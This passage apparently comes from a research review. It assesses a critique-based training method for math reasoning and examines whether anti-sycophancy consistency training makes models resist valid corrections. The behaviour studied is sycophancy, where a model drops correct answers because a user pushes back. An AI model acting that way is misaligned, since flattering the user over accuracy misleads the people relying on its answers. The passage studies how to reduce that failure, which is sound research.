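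| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1 | 0.18 |
| Mathstral-7B | 2 | 0.18 |

Some of the larger figures may be relative gains. Llama-3.2-1B's rise from 33.0% to 35.3% is 2.25 points, or about 6.8% of its original accuracy. A gain of 0.18 points is two or three problems on the full GSM8K test, so there is no clear evidence that the method helped the two larger models.

It is also unclear how much the critiques contributed to the smaller models' gains. Parab describes the baseline in one place as the same training without critiques and in another as ordinary prompting without reinforcement learning. If the second description is right, the improvement could come entirely from training on gold labels.

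Adding more critiques didn't always help. For Llama-3.2-1B, a single critique identified the first wrong step 58% of the time. At least one critique identified it 74% of the time with two critiques and 69% with three. With three, the critiques often contradicted one another, and training became less stable. Training with two critiques takes about four times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. Parab reports that most of the gain remains when the trained model answers without critiques, which takes no more computation than running the original model.

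### Whether consistent models still accept valid corrections

When a user says an answer is wrong, a useful model should keep the answer if it is right and correct it if it is not. Training against sycophancy can make a model better at keeping right answers but worse at correcting wrong ones.

Suppose users object to 50 answers, of which 30 are right and 20 are wrong. A model that keeps 60% of the right answers and corrects 90% of the wrong ones ends up with 36 right answers. If training makes it keep 90% of the right answers but correct only 40% of the wrong ones, it ends up with 35. The loss is much larger if users object mostly to real errors. With 10 right and 40 wrong answers, the same change reduces the number of right answers from 42 to 25.

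BCT made GPT-3.5 much less likely to abandon a right answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but testing r would mean asking the same question after wrong answers. Because the question gives the model no new information, that test wouldn't show how the model responds to a user who explains the mistake.

In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, consistency training made models resist correct cues as well as wrong ones. This raises some concern that it could also make models resist valid corrections. But the cues were part of the original question and included no reasons. A model that ignores an unexplained suggestion might still accept a correction that identifies a faulty step.

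A direct test would start with both right and wrong answers and present the model with valid and invalid objections, each supported by reasons. Measuring k and r before and after consistency training would then show whether the model learned to judge objections or only to resist them.

Training on both kinds of case may avoid the trade-off. Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on questions accompanied by a first answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The target was always the right answer, so the models were trained to keep right first answers and change wrong ones. They report that both k and r were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on right answers. The method by Wang and colleagues described earlier follows the same principle by training on cues that are right half the time. Both methods need gold labels to determine when a change is justified.
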